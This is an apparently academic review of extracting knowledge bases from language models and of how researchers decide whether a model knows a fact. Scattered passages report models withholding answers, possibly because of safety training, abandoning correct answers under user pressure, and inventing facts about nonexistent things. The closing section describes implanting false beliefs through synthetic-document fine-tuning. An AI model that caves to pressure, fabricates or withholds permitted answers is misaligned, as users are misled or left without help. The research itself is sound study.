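The same group has since built two more databases. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the procedure and used GPT-5.1 to write the facts.

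| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

The last three rows come from 1,000 random triples per database. For each triple, a program searched the web and a language model judged whether the results supported it. "Plausible" triples fit the results but are not stated in them, so they remain unverified. Because 61% of the first database is unverified, its 8% figure is a poor guide to how many entries are false. People checked smaller samples and found similar shares of true triples, 75% of 100 for v1.5 and 94.5% of 200 for 2.0.

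Much of the last improvement may come from making clear what each entry is about. GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity an identifier and a short description. When the model produces a name, it receives the triple containing that name and the five most similar existing entries. It then matches the name to one of them, marks it as new or marks it as uncertain. This distinguishes Munich the city from the film *Munich*, and 309 different Faculties of Law from one another. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when the judging model did not have the descriptions. That is not far above the 75.5% for v1.5, which had no descriptions.

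Separating the entities also affects query results. When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, the database listed 365 eurozone members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number is 21. Merging entities correctly is harder with smaller models. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) used open models in *GPTKB Studio*, a public tool for running such extractions, and found 78% of sampled merges correct, compared with 94.5% for GPTKB 2.0.

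In the human check, 2 per cent of the triples were false. At that rate, about 770,000 of the database's 38.4 million entries would be wrong, and nobody has a list of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on four false triples.

None of these checks separates recall from guessing. Once the model has written that someone starred in a film, it can infer that the person is an actor, and it can often guess a person's language from their name. In v1.5, 6.6 million triples give only an entity's type, and another 2.5 million give a nationality or language. A score for guessing alone on each relation, like the one Petroni and colleagues reported for LAMA, would show how much of the 75.5% guessing could account for.

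### What no benchmark asked

GPTKB contains 24,000 triples about hobbies and 84,000 about art styles, and Wikidata had no matching relations for either. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in v1.5 in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, first released as *Mining the Mind*. They found spikes in eighteenth-century dates at 1753 and 1758, the years Linnaeus published two books that founded the modern naming of plants and animals. Recorded deaths in 2024 drop sharply from June, which matches the end of GPT-4.1's training data. The database also holds tens of thousands of image file names for logos and signatures, presumably learned from Wikipedia. Researchers would probably not have thought to write test questions about any of this.

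*Epistemic Twins* (2026) argues that benchmarks and studies of a model's internals find only what the experimenter looks for. Extraction widens the search, but the prompts still limit it, as the topics in v1.5 show. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities and 23.8% to the arts, but only 0.2% to science and none to mathematics. The prompts cover only named things, and much of science concerns things without proper names, such as enzymes and prime numbers. GPT-4.1 could therefore know a great deal of chemistry that the procedure never tests, although Ghosh and colleagues interpret the results as a critical gap in the model's knowledge.

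Ghosh and colleagues also contrast the 75% of triples that were true with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on the MMLU exam questions, and conclude that benchmarks overstate the model's accuracy. The two figures aren't comparable, because MMLU gives the right answer among four options, while extraction includes obscure subjects and counts garbled entries against the model. Of 50 triples that Ghosh and colleagues could not verify, nine had a faulty relation, probably because of the merging.

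Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, draw a similar contrast from extraction in a different form. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, following the links in each article to new subjects, and checked a sample claim by claim. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. They point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's MMLU score. But of the claims that Wikipedia could settle, it supported about 98%:

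68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2) ≈ 98%

The 30.5% could be invented details or true ones that Wikipedia leaves out, and the accuracy of the articles depends largely on which.

### Americans, women and missing husbands

Of the nationalities in v1.5, 31.5% are American, 12.4% British, 3.6% Indian and about 1% Chinese, though Americans are 4.3% of the world's population and Britons about 0.8%. The comparison is crude because the database includes the dead and favours the famous, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way. The skew fits the regional gaps in accuracy that benchmarks had found.

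The gender figures are harder to interpret, because a count of entries depends on which facts a model outputs as well as on whom it has learned about. In v1.5, 196,000 triples give someone's gender as female and 168,000 as male. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model to counter gender bias, but only about 22% of people have a gender listed. In the original GPTKB, the gender entries had nearly twice as many women as men, but by first name 47% of the people were men and 37% women. GPT-4o-mini apparently gave gender more often for women. In GPTKB 2.0 the listed genders lean the other way, with 70,000 male and 34,000 female.

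Marriage gives a cleaner test of consistency. If A is the spouse of B, then B is the spouse of A, and a knowledge base can enforce this with a single rule. Only 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples in the original GPTKB also appear in reverse, and in v1.5 the share is 16%. Some of the missing partners may appear under another spelling. To check whether the procedure had simply not asked for them, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 one-sided marriages and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and invented an answer in the rest. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction only.

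### Running the extraction again

Each of the three GPTKB databases comes from a single run. To see how much repeated runs differ, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about one subject, Vannevar Bush, 100 times. The largest group of similar runs had 52 answers, each with about 21 triples, and together they contained 79 different triples. Some of the 79 are paraphrases, but a single answer clearly leaves out triples the model can produce.

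Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran ten full extractions on each of three narrow topics with GPT-4.1-mini, setting the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero. They compared the entities from two runs using the Jaccard similarity J, the number of shared names divided by the number of different names across both sets. If one run yields Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another yields Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the runs share one name out of four and J is 0.25. They also used embedding similarity to compute the share of names in each run that had a near match in the other. The two temple names count as a match, so the share is 2/3 for the first run and 2/2 for the second, an average of 83%.

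They read a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 as a third of the names recurring, but it means more than that. If two runs of equal size share a fraction x of their names, then

J = x / (2 − x), so x = 2J / (1 + J)

and 0.33 corresponds to about half. The third column of the table applies this formula.

| Topic | Jaccard similarity | Exact matches | Exact or near matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 0.33 | about 50% | 58% |
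| *The Big Bang Theory* | 0.41 | about 58% | 61% |
| DAX 40 companies | 0.51 | about 68% | 69% |

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but "variably expressed", but the last two columns don't support the second half. If the runs differed mainly in wording, near matches would add a lot to the exact ones, and they add only one to eight points. The threshold for a near match was strict, so a looser one would add more. The paper's check of 20 names that appeared in only one run suggests a better explanation, that the entity leading to the name was usually missing from the other run. When a model leaves out one triple, the program may never ask about anything that only that triple leads to.

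Changing the seed or raising the temperature made no more difference than repeating the same run, even when the seed changed from Hammurabi to an obscure goddess. The language of the prompt mattered far more. The Turkish run found 412 entities about Babylon. The Italian run had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours, and it was still producing variations such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". All 30 repeated English runs with GPT-4.1-mini finished on their own, but extractions from three of the five open models did not. One of those models kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name and treating each result as a new person.

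The choice of model matters too. When Saeed and Razniewski started three models from the subject Vannevar Bush and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each, only 7.3% of the subjects were common to all three. The program cut every run off early, so part of the difference may come from the order in which the models reached their subjects.

Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what recurs across several runs. The share of matches on Babylon rose from 58% to 75% when they compared the overlap of three runs with the overlap of another three. Keeping only the overlap reduces coverage, since each overlap held about 560 to 690 entities and a single run about 1,670. Obscure entities recur least, so the method drops the little-known facts that a conventional knowledge base is most likely to lack.

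### What a model leaves out

An extracted database doesn't show what is missing from it. To measure such gaps, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) collected Wikipedia and web text about 10,000 subjects and turned it into about 110 reference triples per subject. It then asked 20 models to write what they knew about a sample of 500 subjects. Precision is the share of a model's triples that the collected text supports, and recall is the share of reference triples that the model's answer covers.

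Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9%, with a precision of 64.0%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but covered only 8.9% of the reference triples. As a control, the researchers ran triples from Wikipedia through the precision check, which accepted 91.5% of them. When they replaced the objects with wrong ones, it accepted 2.2%.

The demonstration paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026) concludes that models mainly fail by omitting facts and seldom by stating false ones. Low recall is better evidence for this than the 30.5% of claims in the encyclopedia that are undecided, since the model did write those claims. But when a model omits a fact in response to an open prompt, that is weak evidence that the fact isn't stored. The prompt asks for 5 to 10 triples on obscure subjects, which can hardly cover 110 triples. Raising the suggested numbers increased GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to 27.4%,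 after which it levelled off. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low reasoning effort, but for only 15 at high effort. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it withhold answers.

Hu and colleagues treat an extraction as a lower bound on what a model knows, as Petroni and colleagues did with LAMA scores. Guesses weaken both claims, because a guess can be counted as something the model knows. Giordano and Razniewski tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 100 things that don't exist, and it wrote 1,944 triples about 43 of them.

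### Models as helpers

Several years before GPTKB 2.0, Razniewski and colleagues argued that language models could not replace knowledge bases, partly because a model cites no sources and mixes up things that share a name. They thought models should instead help people build knowledge bases, and proposed using them to check new entries. When someone adds the triple (Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award), for example, a curator would ask a model about it and reject the entry if the model gave it little support. They thought models would need to become much more accurate before they could be used to propose new facts.

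Most of those advances have now been made. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, and web searches confirmed that about nine in ten of these exist. GPTKB 2.0 cost $6,992 and contains roughly 36 million true triples, which works out to about 0.02 cents per true triple. A 2018 estimate put the cost per triple at $2 to $6 for manual construction and 1 to 15 cents for automated methods. The GPTKB figure doesn't include the cost of checking, but a curator could check each proposed entry by searching the web and keep the page as its source.

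The rest of their argument still holds. GPTKB 2.0 attaches no sources to its triples, and its facts end where GPT-5.1's training data ends. It distinguishes the two Munichs because Hu and colleagues added identifiers and descriptions to the model's output. A curator can correct a wrong entry in the database, but GPT-5.1 will still give the old answer. Hu and colleagues call the database an approximation of the model's beliefs and warn against treating it as a reference work.

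Extraction results are weaker evidence of how well models can check entries, because judging a proposed fact is easier than producing it unprompted. Still, models leave out so many documented facts during extraction, which is a reason for caution about rejecting entries they fail to support. A model's agreement may also be less independent than it looks. Razniewski and colleagues valued models as a second opinion drawn from text, but that text includes Wikipedia, so a model may well confirm a mistake that Wikipedia and Wikidata share.

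## What it takes to say that a model knows a fact

Hu and colleagues write about a model's beliefs, and other researchers write just as freely about what a model knows. Each study has its own rule for deciding from a model's answers what it believes or knows, and the rules differ so much that the same answers can count as knowledge in one study and ignorance in another.

### One fact and nine answers

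Suppose that an architect called Marta Olsvik designed the Halvik lighthouse and no other. (Both are invented.) A researcher asks a model nine questions about it:

| Type of question | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five direct wordings | "Who designed the Halvik lighthouse?" | Marta Olsvik four times, Jens Holm once |
| Two reverse questions | "Which lighthouse did Marta Olsvik design?" | Skarnes both times |
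| One completion | A source text about the lighthouse, cut off before the architect's name | Marta Olsvik |
| One multiple-choice question | Four architects to choose from | Marta Olsvik |

The next table applies the rules from earlier sections to these answers. Two of the rules come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and one from PRISM, the sorting procedure of Saynova and colleagues.

| Rule | What it asks for | Verdict |
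|---|---|---|
| One template | The right answer to the single wording tested | Known with four of the wordings, not with the fifth |
| Any wording | The right answer to at least one direct wording | Known |
| Every wording | The right answer to all five | Not known |
| Paraphrase consistency | Agreement between pairs of wordings | 6 pairs out of 10 |
| Multiple choice | The right option | Known |
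| Encoded | The right completion of the source text | Encoded |
| Known, in the five profiles | Right answers to both direct and reverse questions | Not known |
| Exact recall, in PRISM | The right answer among the top three for at least five wordings, and no sign of a shortcut | Depends on the fifth wording |

The six agreeing pairs come from the four matching answers. The score would be the same if the model had said Jens Holm four times and Marta Olsvik once, so it alone can't show whether the model knows the fact.

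The model encodes the fact but does not know it, which Calderon and colleagues class as a recall failure unless the model can answer correctly with thinking. If they dropped the reverse questions, whether the fact counted as known would depend on which two direct wordings they chose. Of the ten possible pairs, six contain only wordings the model answers correctly, and four include the one it gets wrong.

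If Marta Olsvik is not among the model's top three answers to the fifth wording, PRISM's procedure classifies the fact as guesswork, even though the model named her as the architect four times.

### Five accounts from philosophy

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five accounts of knowledge from philosophy and turned each into a condition that a model could meet. The lighthouse answers satisfy some of them and leave others open:

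| Account | A model knows a true fact if | The lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | It is confident of the fact and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Not known, because the Skarnes answers contradict it |
| Justified true belief | It is confident of the fact and can give a sound reason | Open, because nobody asked for a reason |
| Knowledge as basic | The fact is in its "knowledge bank" | Depends on what counts as the bank |
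| Intellectual virtue | It believes the fact only because it aims at the truth | Open |
| Predictive accuracy | It probably believes the fact and whatever follows from it that matters for the task | Known, if the task needs only direct answers |

By this standard, work in the LAMA tradition tests only part of what it claims to measure, because it counts a right answer as a true belief but seldom tests the belief's consequences. Fierro and colleagues also point out that research on editing facts often selects "known" facts by one correct completion but then judges the edit on several paraphrases. If the model would have failed on those paraphrases before the edit, the edit can look worse than it was.

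One test of these accounts used Llama 3 8B and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So the model does not know the fact under the coherence account. It does know it under the justification account, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation, and under the predictive accuracy account, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

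The contradiction arises only if answering "no" to "Do mammals lay eggs?" is a claim about every mammal. Many people who know about platypuses would also answer "no", meaning that mammals generally don't. The coherence account is also very demanding, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The virtue account was the most popular among philosophers, at 62%, and tied with justified true belief among computer scientists, at 57%. Both accounts are hard to test on a model. Predictive accuracy, the account closest to current testing practice, had little support. 60% of philosophers disagreed with it, though Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question put some people off. When asked whether language models currently know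 anything, 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists said yes. The samples are small, and the answers date from 2024, when models were much weaker than today's.

### What inconsistency proves

The lighthouse answers could mean that the model knows nothing about the lighthouse and has only learned which names tend to follow which strings of words. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues more generally that when a system stores knowledge as associations between strings, its degrees of confidence attach to phrasings and not to the propositions they express. A proposition has one truth value however someone words it, so a system that is confident in one wording and not in another has no single attitude to the proposition. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Donald Davidson went further and held that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit with one another would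 not be beliefs.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* says that a pure language model would refute its claim if the model's confidence stayed coherent across paraphrases of a proposition, translations of it and the cases it entails. No current model is known to do this fully, but models are moving in that direction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models more often pass consistency checks on their stated beliefs. If coherence comes in degrees and rises with scale, a few inconsistent answers are weak evidence that a model has no attitude to a proposition.

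Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a different sceptical argument, based on how models work. He argues that a bare language model only predicts sequences, and warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. A model trained to predict text may likewise track facts because facts help it predict. Their reply shows that a model could know things, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

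The opposing reading is that the model has the fact but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Conversations give the clearest cases, because a model's weights don't change during them. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed a false answer on it for up to four turns, with a contradiction, a confident assertion, insistence and an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions. When asked those 300 again, it answered only 24 correctly in the same conversation, but 267 in a fresh one.

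The two follow-up prompts also differed in wording, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 cases with the same final question. The model was right 16 times when given the whole conversation and 42 times when the history included only the original question and a neutral reply. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested this way, the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One DeepSeek model answered all 62 questions correctly, each in the same conversation in which it had just accepted the false answer.

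The models could already answer all of these questions in two wordings, so the results reveal little about questions that a model gets wrong from the start. The lighthouse model's reverse answers may be wrong because it never stored the link from Olsvik to Halvik. A researcher could blame any failure on poor access unless they have to name a condition in which the model does produce the fact, and show that this condition doesn't supply the answer.

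### Knowing by degrees

Both readings assume that the model either has the fact or lacks it. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, rejects that assumption for people. He holds that someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed, for example, to say so when asked, to look there when they want a beer, and to feel surprise if it is gone. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person believes it if they have most of these dispositions and doesn't if they have none. *In Between* (2001) argues that intermediate cases are common, and that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes them accurately.

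The account excuses some failures. If Joe denies having beer out of stinginess, that doesn't count against his belief, because the failure is confined to particular circumstances and he would behave normally otherwise. Similarly, if the fifth wording is so awkward that the model fails on it for nearly every fact, its failure on the lighthouse is excusable. Two wrong reverse answers are harder to excuse, since the questions aren't odd. If we don't excuse them, the model partly knows who designed the lighthouse.

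Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up belief, so whether a machine genuinely believes something becomes a question about consciousness. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he sets that question aside and defines belief* by behaviour. Among other things, a model with a belief* would consistently state the fact when asked directly and often rely on it when it is relevant to something else. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly allows people to ascribe knowledge and belief to models, so long as those terms carry no heavy metaphysical commitments.

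Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea of a degree of belief into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether one number z between 0 and 1 could predict all 16. For a yes-or-no decision j, the model is

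logit P(yes) = a_j + b_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The constants a_j and b_j are fixed for each prompt, while z varies by case. For the most capable models, values of z inferred from some of the answers correctly predicted the order of the other answers for about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases. Accuracy was much lower for weaker models.

The same formula could describe an awkward template. Take a fact with z = 0.8, and let b_j be 1. An easy wording with a_j = 0 gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a hard one with a_j = −2 gives it about 35% of the time. On this account, the model has a single attitude to the fact, and the wordings differ in how well they bring it out. If so, a fact that fails on easy wordings should rarely pass on hard ones, which can be tested over many facts. Smolin and Wilder did not run that test, and their cases concern judgments from information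 in the prompt, so whether stored facts behave this way remains open.

One objection to dispositional accounts of belief is that they describe behaviour without explaining it. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts them with accounts that identify a belief with whatever causes the behaviour. The difference matters for probing because a model that infers a birthplace from a surname and one that has stored the birthplace may give the same answers to every ordinary question.

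### Stored, usable and used

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the information is in the weights, whether the model can use it reliably, and whether a particular answer came from that information.

The best evidence that a fact is in the weights is that it can be recovered under some favourable condition that could not have supplied it. The completion of the lighthouse text therefore needs a control for clues in the text, and a probe of internal states needs a control for what the probe itself has learned. The multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence, because guessing is right a quarter of the time. None of these tests shows that a user could get the fact by asking for it.

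Accuracy across every wording, reverse questions and Dutta's conversations all measure behaviour, specifically whether a model uses a fact reliably. A high score doesn't show where the answers came from, because a model can guess from a name and still be right when the question is reworded.

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, researchers have to examine what caused its answer. Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study recall in GPT-2 XL, which had completed all of them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts, such as names that hint at the answer, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Both figures are based on indirect evidence (obscurity was estimated from Wikipedia page views), and a model can have stored a fact even when the subject's name hints at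 it. Even so, many of the facts were doubtful examples of recall.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) proposes a stricter test based on the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge. A network that merely conforms to a fact might have memorised "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to Paris" as separate input-output pairs. A network with tacit knowledge processes both through one internal mechanism. The two networks can behave identically, but altering the shared mechanism changes the answer in every wording, while altering one memorised pair changes the answer only for that wording.

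Budding cites the editing method ROME as preliminary evidence, because an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changes its answers to paraphrased prompts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a strong enough new association with the subject's name could override several separate memories at once. Hase and colleagues also found that such edits succeed at many layers. A better test would be to delete a component and check whether the original answers all fail together.

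Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar requirement, which they call use, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. In their toy example, a model advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella. If shifting its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was relying on that representation. They treat all four as matters of degree and concede that use is hard to test in general, because nobody understands a model's overall procedure well enough to say how a belief should affect its output.

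### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A company auditing a product should care mainly about reliable use. If one user in five asks about the lighthouse in the fifth wording, one in five gets the wrong architect, even though the model encodes the fact. The audit should use the wordings, reverse questions and pushback that users produce, and count refusals separately from false answers. In one of Dutta and colleagues' tests, models that had accepted a false answer were asked again with the full conversation in view. Of 126 replies, 68 were right, 20 repeated the falsehood and 36 declined or hedged. The auditor also needs some evidence about what causes the model's answers, because a model that guesses from names will be wrong about people whose names are misleading.

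Researchers studying how models store facts can learn from a single correct answer under favourable conditions, but they learn little from a failure on an ordinary question. They have to rule out guesses and clues in the prompt, and they need to intervene on the model's internals to show whether different wordings draw on one stored fact.

Judging whether a fact has been removed from a model, for instance because it is private or dangerous, calls for the most permissive definition of knowledge. By the every-wording rule, the model in the example never knew who designed the lighthouse, so a removal method that did nothing would count as a success. Removal should count as successful only if no wording, reverse question, source text or probe recovers the fact more often than it would from a model that had never learned it. Multiple-choice accuracy should fall to about the level of such a model.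 A score far below that would suggest that the edited model still recognises the answer and avoids it.

Showing that a fact has been replaced takes more evidence still, because the new one has to behave like something the model learned in the ordinary way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this mostly on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is about 350°F). They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for true statements. Telling the model the claim in a prompt changed its behaviour in related tasks, but the model abandoned it when challenged. A method that edits specific weights did badly on all these tests.

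Models trained further on 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, often passed all three checks. The training worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. A test using only one of these tasks would have given a clear result but missed the inconsistency.
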